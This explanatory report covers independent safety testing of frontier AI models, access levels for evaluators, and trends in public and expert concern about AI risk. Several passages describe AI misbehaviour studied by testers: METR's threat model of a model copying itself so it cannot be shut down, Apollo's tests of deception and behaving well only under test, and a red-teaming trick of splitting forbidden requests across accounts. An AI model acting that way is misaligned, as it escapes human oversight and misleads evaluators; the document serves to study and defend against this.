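# Concern about frontier AI risk and the demand for outside safety testing

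## What is outside safety testing of frontier AI?

Outside safety testing, also called third-party or external testing, is the assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, its safeguards or its developer's safety practices by people the developer does not employ. Such testing mostly concerns the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies test their own models before release, but they earn money by releasing them, and outsiders can rarely check how they reached their conclusions. In late September 2026, executives of six companies signed a White House document whose voluntary pledges include working with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

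### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as one whose scores on a broad set of ability tests are at most one year behind the best available. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is an example. A model can leave the frontier without changing, as competitors release more capable models.

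Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties, very large economic loss or lasting loss of human control. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve developers' safety policies, quotes one example, the company Magic's concern about a model that could help a malicious non-expert make a viable pandemic agent.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave, such as a set of questions about laboratory procedure used to find out whether the model could help someone grow a pathogen. Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harmful use or behaviour. For example, a filter might block requests for help with hacking. Red teaming is an attempt to defeat a model's safeguards with the tricks a malicious user would try, such as splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and sending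 them through several accounts.

An audit covers more than an evaluation. The auditor checks a company's claims, records and procedures against a stated standard, and may also run evaluations. If a developer claims to encrypt every saved copy of its model, for example, an auditor can inspect the storage systems to verify this. Brundage and colleagues compare this with financial auditing. In their comparison, the "system card", a report that developers publish with a new model, corresponds to the company's accounts, and the auditor checks whether it is reliable. The wider scope matters because a model can do well on every evaluation even if its developer stores it insecurely.

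### Who does the testing

Developers do most testing themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams first test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and, if it has, whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. These teams know the system best and have the most computing power. But their employer has a launch date to meet, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early.

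A developer can also hire a contractor to extend its own team, for instance to design a virology test or provide extra staff during a busy month. In that case the developer decides what to test, and the contractor's staff are outsiders only in that another firm employs them.

An independent body checks whether the developer's methods support the developer's conclusions, or chooses its own methods. The Forum calls the first a confirmatory assessment, in which the tester repeats the company's tests or reviews its reasoning. It calls the second a "robustness" assessment, in which the tester tries something different to see whether the safety claim holds. The tester's independence is limited in practice because testing anything beyond the public product requires the developer's permission, usually under a private contract with confidential terms.

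A government institute runs similar tests but answers to a state. It is well suited to testing on classified subjects, since developers may lack both the data and the expertise to do so. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, put it at a few dozen organisations worldwide when he spoke to NPR. The names that come up most often are these:

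- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tests how far models can act on their own over long and complex tasks.
- Apollo Research tests whether models deceive, and whether they behave well only because they have recognised a test.
- Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI systems behave; its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the testers' industry group.
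- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests biological capabilities. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe its shift from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it expands someone's power to do harm.
- Irregular is a private firm that tests hacking ability, including that of OpenAI's GPT-5.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.
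- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is its American counterpart and has done the same.

METR is among the oldest outside testers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher. She told TIME that she wanted a neutral third party to develop evaluations, and that as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees she expected to be more effective from outside. She started alone that year within another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, under the name ARC Evals. The group tested GPT-4 before its release and became a separate organisation in December 2023. By its own account, METR also introduced the idea, in 2023, that developers should publish safety policies tied to test results. So one of the first outside testers helped create the need for testing, and the demand is not simply a response to public worry.

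### Levels of access

What a tester can find out depends heavily on what the developer provides. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the options in detail.

A tester with access only to the public product uses the same interface as any customer. The tester can learn what an ordinary user can get the model to do and whether the safeguards hold up against common tricks, but learns little about what the model could do if it did not refuse. Query limits may also leave too few results for sound statistics. Because the model is already on sale, any dangerous ability the tester finds is already available to the public.

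The next step is to give the tester a version of the model with the safeguards removed. Developers call this a "helpful-only" model, because they have left out the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The tester can use it to measure the model's underlying ability, and can compare it with the public version to estimate how much protection the safeguards add. Access to the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering, can also help the tester tell whether a wrong answer comes from inability, a disguised refusal or lack of effort.

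Internal checkpoints are copies of the model that the developer saves during training. A tester who has several can follow how an ability grows and judge how soon it might become dangerous. With information about the training data, a tester can see which hazardous subjects the model may have learned and sometimes whether it had seen the test questions in advance. Some testers would also train the model on new material, or examine its internal numerical states while it works. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods uncovered abilities that ordinary questioning had missed. They also warn that a tester who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each word may be able to work out parts of its design, and that notes on how to get round a safeguard are dangerous if they leak.

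A tester with access like an employee's can read internal documents and logs, interview staff, and examine models that the company uses only in-house. The tester can then learn whether the company applied the safeguards it described and whether its internal results match the published ones. In September 2026 Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. A draft European Union measure would give the European Commission every level of access that a developer's own staff have, including access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed the measure, arguing that testing through an interface alone misses some of the largest risks.

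Specialists often compress all this into the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a paper from 2024, defines them (*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*) 

by how much of the system a user can reach: only inputs and outputs, some of the inner workings, or all of them. It adds a fourth term, "outside-the-box", for documents, training data and internal findings. Later writers sort the same items differently. Charnock and colleagues count a helpful-only model as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues file it under outside-the-box. A claim that testers had "grey-box access" therefore means little until someone lists what they could actually do.

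Access also includes the time testers are given. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio agreed to five days for Astra and got four, as NPR found in its disclosure. Charnock and colleagues argue that with less than about three weeks, testers can find obvious weaknesses but usually cannot build new tests or rerun failed ones.

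### One test from start to finish

METR's early work on self-replication shows how the parts of a test fit together. Barnes explained the method to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*.

The testers begin with a threat model, a story of how something very bad might happen. In this case, an AI model earns money, rents computers and copies itself across the internet until nobody can switch it off. The testers then list the steps this would require, such as finding someone willing to rent the AI enough computing power while a government tries to stop it.

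Next they turn those activities into tasks that a computer can run and score repeatedly. The tasks lose some realism, because nobody can let a model make deals with real criminals. The most realistic task might take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing, so the testers also write many shorter, cheaper ones, which makes the result depend less on luck. According to Barnes, an ordinary benchmark is usually just a data set, whereas testers design an evaluation by working backwards from a particular danger and include instructions for running it properly.

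The next step is elicitation, the attempt to draw out everything the model can do. METR's researchers look for the best prompts, supply useful tools and train the model further on skills it would need, such as searching many files. They practise on a development set of tasks and remove failures unrelated to ability before measuring the model on a separate test set. They give the model every advantage because a model that fails under these conditions will probably also fail under less favourable ones.

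Scoring takes more judgement than counting successes, because a low score can reflect a bad task or a bad choice as easily as a lack of skill. Barnes gives the example of a task that works on a researcher's laptop but becomes impossible in a data centre, because a website mistakes the visitor for a bot. An Anthropic engineer who tried one of METR's tasks scored zero after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that did not work.

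The models that METR tested this way by 2024 did badly even with all the help, and METR was fairly confident that slightly stronger models would too. That conclusion cannot be extended to the models of 2026.

The tester then writes a report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends giving enough detail for readers to judge the quality and limits of the evaluation and, where feasible, for other testers to repeat it. Some organisations publish the full report, but often the public sees only a short passage in the developer's system card.

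The developer decides what happens after testing. Of the twelve safety policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine set capability thresholds and nine named conditions for halting a release. OpenAI applied such a threshold to Astra, although it ran the tests itself. It counts a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By the September launch, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. It released the model after isolating it more strictly, encrypting the checkpoints, beginning to monitor everything the model did and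 introducing an evaluation that could block internal use.

### Stated, commercial and regulatory demand

"Demand for outside testing" can mean stated demand (what people say they want in polls), commercial demand (what someone pays or contracts for), or regulatory demand (what a law requires). Each can change without the others.

Brundage and colleagues cite a 2025 Gallup poll in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to self-assessment by companies, and even to direct testing by government. Such polls measure stated demand, from people who don't have to pay for the testing or accept a later release date.

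Commercial demand for testing requires buyers with a budget and a private reason to spend it. A hospital might want an audited model because it cannot judge the model's safety itself, and an insurer might want the audit to set a price. Both are protecting themselves, often against ordinary failures like false medical information or faulty code. A catastrophe would fall largely on people who never bought anything, so even severe worry about one may lead to few purchases. A developer that pays for careful testing also bears costs that a less careful rival avoids. A commentary in Tech Policy Press describes growing demand for independent assessments, no suitable way to fund them, and philanthropy filling part of the gap. Donations can therefore expand testing even while commercial demand stays weak.

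Regulatory demand depends on legislators, who may ignore a worried public or act before most voters have thought about the issue. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law yet required third-party evaluation. If one did, developers would have to pay for testing whether or not their customers cared, and commercial demand would rise. But it might hardly rise if a government institute did the testing at public expense. The White House pledge doesn't fit neatly into either category, because no law compels the six companies to keep it, and it becomes commercial demand only when one of them signs a contract with a tester.

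## How has public concern about AI changed since 2021?

Americans are more worried about AI than they were in 2021, and most of the increase came between 2022 and 2023. Overall concern has barely changed since then in the longest annual series, although young adults have become more worried and several other measures rose again in 2025 and 2026. These trends are for AI in general, and worry about catastrophic risk is harder to track because pollsters have asked about it in many different ways.

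### Questions repeated in the same words

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, has asked adults every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results up to June 2026. The last three columns below show the percentage who were more concerned than excited in three of Pew's four age groups.

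| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 | 59 |

The 14-point jump in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, though the timing alone does not prove that ChatGPT caused it. Overall concern has been flat since then, but between 2023 and 2026 it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64.

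Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 points, so the two-point rise since 2025 may be noise. Pew Research Center (2026) also notes that everyone on its panel answered online until June 2024, whereas some now answer by telephone, and people can respond differently to a live interviewer. That change came too late to explain the 2023 jump. A more basic limit is that Pew measures a balance of feelings, so someone who is both very excited and very concerned belongs in the middle column, along with someone who has hardly thought about the subject.

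Gallup and Bentley University have repeatedly asked Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% chose more harm, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as the 40% in 2023. Whether concern appears to have risen therefore depends on the starting year. Young adults are again the exception, as the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who saw more harm rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

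The Quinnipiac University Poll, which telephones people at random, covers a shorter period but shows a larger change. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Sampling error would rarely produce an 11-point gap. But the share expecting more good than harm fell by only four points, from 38% to 34%, while the share without an opinion fell by seven. The change may therefore have come more from undecided people forming an opinion than from optimists changing theirs.

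Two other series measure stronger feelings. In December 2025, Fox News found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 30% of Americans felt angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024. These results are consistent with Pew's flat trend if the worried half of the country has grown little since 2023 but has come to feel more strongly. That is plausible, but comparing different questions put to different samples can't confirm it.

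### Why separate polls do not make a trend

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on AI opinion is rare and that most surveys measure opinion only at a single point in time. Lining up different surveys by date to find a trend can be misleading, as three 2026 polls on the speed of AI development show.

In February, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) found 71% on a similar question in early May. In October, the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found 64%, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The pollsters used different wording, samples and answer options, so these figures don't show that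 alarm rose in spring and subsided by autumn.

The answer options alone can change the apparent trend. In Pew's results, 16% were "not sure", while the three answers in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99%, leaving almost nobody undecided. Excluding undecided people from both polls puts the "too fast" share at 75% in February and 65% in October. The polls show either no change or a ten-point fall, depending on whether undecided people are counted.

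The format of a question matters at least as much. Quinnipiac asked in late March how concerned people were about AI, and 80% said "very" or "somewhat". About ten days later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to pick any number of feelings about advances in AI from a list. Only 47% picked "concerned", while 54% picked "cautious". People with mild doubts can choose "somewhat concerned" on a scale but a milder word from a list.

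Chapman University has published an annual survey of American fears for twelve years. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news article, reports that AI entered the top ten for the first time in 2026. That was also the first year in which the researchers included questions specifically about AI, so the ranking shows how AI compared with other fears in 2026 but cannot show that the fear is new.

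### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters asked about the subject again in September, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

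Other September polls show similar concern. Most Americans believe AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll described in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most respondents worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, though the public preferred slowing development to stopping it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports both growing alarm and high hopes for AI.

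Quinnipiac's repeated question offers little evidence that people became more pessimistic about AI over the summer. In September, 53% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, against 55% in March. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the September sample as 1,202 adults and the margin of error as 3.5 points. The March margin was 3.3 points, so the margin on the difference between the two polls is nearly five points. The true change could range from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three, which rules out a large increase in this kind of pessimism.

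Quinnipiac's figures do not rule out a large increase in fear of catastrophe, or a decrease, because the question is about daily life. People encounter AI as a homework helper, a customer-service bot or a threat to their wages, and someone may find it useful every day while thinking it could eventually kill everyone. Quinnipiac's March release has no question about human survival to compare with the 73%.

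Earlier polls by other organisations cannot supply the missing baseline. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% were concerned in March 2026 that a technology would cause the end of the human race. That question covered every technology and asked about something that "will" happen, while Quinnipiac's, which produced the 73% figure, covered future AI and what it "could potentially" do. A person who gives extinction a 5% chance might reasonably say yes to Quinnipiac's question and no to YouGov's. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of voters told pollsters for the magazine The Argument in late May and early June that human extinction because of AI was "likely", which is a stricter test still. The three figures differ at least partly because the questions did, and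 nobody can say how much of the gap reflects events.

### What people worry about, and how much it matters to them

Many people who worry about grave harm from AI are thinking of human misuse. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so autonomously. Outside testing can address both dangers, but they require different tests.

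More familiar harms attract broader agreement. In the YouGov survey from March, in which 41% worried about the end of the human race, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. Worry about jobs has also grown on repeated questions:

- Pew found 71% expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.
- Gallup, with a ten-year horizon, found 79%, up from 73% in 2025.
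- Quinnipiac found 70% expecting fewer job opportunities in March 2026, up from 56% in April 2025.

The three pollsters used different time spans and wording, so their levels are not comparable, but each series rose. This is better evidence of a trend than anything available on extinction. People are less worried about their own jobs, though that concern has also grown. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21%.

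People oppose data centres, which house the computers that run AI, for different reasons again. In March, 65% of Americans opposed having one in their community and 24% supported it. When Quinnipiac gave the opponents three possible reasons, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Safety-testing a model would not address any of these complaints, so opposition to data centres is weak evidence that people want testing.

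How much people worry about an issue also differs from its salience, meaning how highly they rank it against other issues. Jain reports both for the same 3,008 registered voters. While 27% thought AI would probably cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all respondents, did not name AI in their top two.

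This may be because some voters expect the danger to arrive long after the next election, or doubt that politicians can do anything about it. Others may have answered "likely" to express unease rather than to make a forecast they would act on. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares it with abortion, where polling gave little warning of how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans. His poll predates most of the summer's incidents, so AI may have moved up the list since.

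People can also fear AI without making it a political priority. In the Chapman survey of April 2026, 51.9% of respondents were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process. This fear ranked third among all those tested, behind corrupt officials and a new world war, and level with the fear that a loved one would fall seriously ill. But respondents could fear everything on the list, whereas Jain's voters could choose only two issues.

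### Differences by party, age and country

For several years Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. By June 2025 the parties were about even, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), which reposts Pew's text. In 2026 polls Democrats are often more worried, especially in how strongly they feel. Quinnipiac found in March that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned, and YouGov found in September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In AP-NORC's October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

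These questions differ from Pew's, so the answers cannot show when the parties changed places. Who holds power may affect opinion. President Trump has resisted a slowdown, and 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI. Democrats who dislike him may have become warier of AI because he champions it. If so, part of the gap could reverse under another president even if AI stayed the same.

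Surveys disagree about how concern varies with age. In Pew's 2026 results, adults under 30 were nearly as concerned as those over 65, and AP-NORC found more concern about speed among people under 30 than among those over 60. In June, however, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that only 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were concerned, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. The institute is an advocacy group that surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys. Weighting can correct for having too few young people, but it can't easily correct for young volunteers being unusually comfortable with technology. The institute also used a different question, with a neutral option. Pew recruits its panel at random and has repeated its question for six years, so its finding deserves more weight.

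People who know more about AI or use it more are not consistently less worried about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried, close to the 50% of all Americans. In the Chapman survey, 46% of weekly users feared harm to politics, compared with 55% of people who never used AI, but this may be because people who are already relaxed about AI use it more.

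Americans are also unusually anxious about AI. In June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited, a higher share than in many of the 24 other countries in Pew Research Center's comparison (2023, since updated). A comparison from a single year cannot show whether concern has risen abroad as it has in the United States. The trend described above is American, so it would be a mistake to use it to explain European or Asian testing laws.

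### Support for testing, standards and a slowdown

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Distrust of the developers is a likely reason. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot.

About four in ten people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, so politicians are not an obvious alternative to the companies. Scientists have more support. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey on who should determine how advanced AI develops, respondents put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of the companies. The institute has a stake in the answer, but respondents to Gallup's 2025 poll on who should evaluate AI also favoured independent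 experts.

The 86% measures demand for outside testing only indirectly, because a standard can be independent if outsiders wrote it, even when the company checks its own compliance. The AI Policy Institute came closer to measuring that demand. It found 71% in favour of mandatory safety testing before release and 13% against, with 72% support in both parties. It also found 59% support for national-security testing by the federal government. Support varied with the wording, from 59% to 78% across eight questions on federal oversight, but was always a majority.

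Support for stopping development is far less stable. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety. Nearly three-quarters of the same sample supported slow, heavily regulated development, which means many respondents supported both. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose one of four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

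The AI Policy Institute deliberately tested support for a ban against two alternatives. The ban would block AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred it to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Most voters evidently saw the ban as a way to reject having no rules. Quoting only the first result would overstate support for a ban.

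People also agree more readily when a question offers no alternative. The same institute asked people whether they agreed or disagreed that the most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch, and 86% agreed. Many respondents tend to say yes to a reasonable-sounding statement, and few would think of an argument against an off switch unless someone supplied one. When Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, 59% chose strict regulation and 25% chose minimal regulation.

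Support for standards in the Quinnipiac poll does not show what most respondents would give up to get them. The question mentions slower development as a tradeoff, which makes it seem more demanding than a plain yes-or-no question, but 77% of the same respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop. A harder question would mention a tradeoff they would dislike, such as a higher subscription price or a later medical discovery.

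Public support for AI oversight becomes less lopsided when the question involves a real dispute. Fox News (2026) found in May that voters largely agreed on the need for regulation but split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act alone. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans opposed it. Safety testing could divide people in the same way once a proposal specifies who does the testing and whether it also applies to foreign competitors.

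Pollsters can reduce the problem by explaining a policy before they ask about it. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland uses a questionnaire that first describes AI's benefits and the concerns about it, then takes respondents through options for regulation. Their answers are better informed, but most voters will never receive such a briefing. The answers indicate what the public might want after thinking about testing, whereas ordinary polls record a quick reaction.

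## How worried are AI experts, and where do they disagree?

AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. In the latest large survey, about half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or more. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, have given much lower figures, and some safety researchers at the leading AI companies give much higher ones.

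### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times. It writes to every author it can reach who has recently published in certain leading venues. It drew on two venues for the first two surveys and six from 2023. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have hardly changed, so the series can show a trend.

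The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but its results appeared only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the main figures. The risk columns below show the probability researchers gave that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", in which people survive but lose control of their future. The last column gives the year by which researchers thought there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

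| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median risk | Mean risk | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | n/a | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% | 15.7% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 16.2% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 18.3% | 2042 |

The 2016 risk figure comes from a different question, about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as extinction. In later surveys, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the question, so only some saw the one in the table. In 2022, just 149 people answered it.

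Timelines shortened much more than risk estimates rose. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date came forward by 12 years, while the median risk stayed at 5% and the mean rose by half a percentage point. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the mean on the question about extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. The 2024 survey is the first in the series to suggest a general rise in risk estimates, but the doubling of the median overstates that rise.

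### Why the averages differ

Suppose nine researchers give these estimates, in per cent: 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 80. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total divided by nine, 16%, which is higher than the median because the 80% answer makes up more than half of the total. The real answers are similarly lopsided. In 2023, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

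If the researcher who said 5% changes the answer to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only about half a point. Something like this probably happened between 2023 and 2024, since people tend to answer in round numbers and many choose 5% or 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. In 2024, the share was 51% across all versions, just enough to make the median 10%. A quarter of researchers gave at least 25%.

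The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks. The mean gives more weight to the worried minority, which may help someone deciding how much to spend on precautions, but a few extreme answers can change it a lot.

As in the public polls, wording affects the answers. In 2023, researchers asked about extinction or disempowerment from any future AI advance gave a median probability of 5%. Others, asked only about such outcomes caused by human failure to control an advanced AI system, gave a median of 10%. These estimates are inconsistent, because the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Naming a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

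The timeline answers are even less consistent. In 2024, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task by 2042, but put the same chance of every occupation being automatable at 2098. The survey could not fully explain the 56-year gap. The gap suggests that the first estimate's shift from 2047 to 2042 is better evidence of the direction of opinion than of when machines will reach that point.

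A more radical objection is that people say "5%" when they mean something tiny. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes an experiment in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then gave estimates as "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those given under the usual prompt. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found this effect, and that someone who meant a tiny number would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

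### Who answers

People who are worried about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. In an extreme case, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50%, compared with 5% among researchers on almost the same question.

AI Impacts tries to limit this bias. It pays respondents, and its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of people who answered anything that year reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. Researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%, which is good evidence that people who were already very worried about AI did not produce the 2023 result.

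But the response rate fell from 15% to 10% in the next survey, so part of the apparent rise in 2024 may come from a change in who answered. The sample probably also has too few people from the frontier companies, which publish less than they used to. It could also be biased in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

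Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that speculation about extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Researchers do worry more about familiar harms. In 2024, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites a separate survey of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, though researchers, like voters, can take a risk seriously without ranking it first.

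Researchers who think AI poses a serious risk do not necessarily want to slow it down. In 2024, 34% of surveyed researchers said a faster global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% said a slower pace would, and 29% chose the current pace. The share wanting a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. Researchers agreed far more about safety research, with 72% wanting society to give it higher priority.

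All of this predates the models and incidents of 2026. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 published AI researchers in early October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced AI, according to Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet almost half expected AI's long-term effects to be good. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development. These results are consistent with researchers becoming more worried since 2024, but they don't establish that this happened.

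### Superforecasters and specialists

Knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects on the world. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, therefore brought superforecasters and subject specialists together in a 2022 tournament. *Forecasting Existential Risk* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%.

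The participants spent months exchanging arguments and had a financial incentive to persuade one another, but the gap barely closed. The institute then tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, and after weeks of discussion neither group had moved far towards the other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports that the concerned group ended at a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

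The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One was whether METR or a similar tester would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even people whose estimates of the danger differed more than a hundredfold thought an outside test could be informative, though they did not expect it to settle the matter. The researchers calculated that answering one of the best cruxes would close only about one point of the 20-point gap on average.

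The groups were closer on the distant future. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and concerned participants 40%, that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. So much of their disagreement was about how soon things could go badly wrong. Sceptics expected more obstacles and more time for society to respond.

Superforecasters in the tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low expectations of AI progress, but they could still be right that humanity will survive it.

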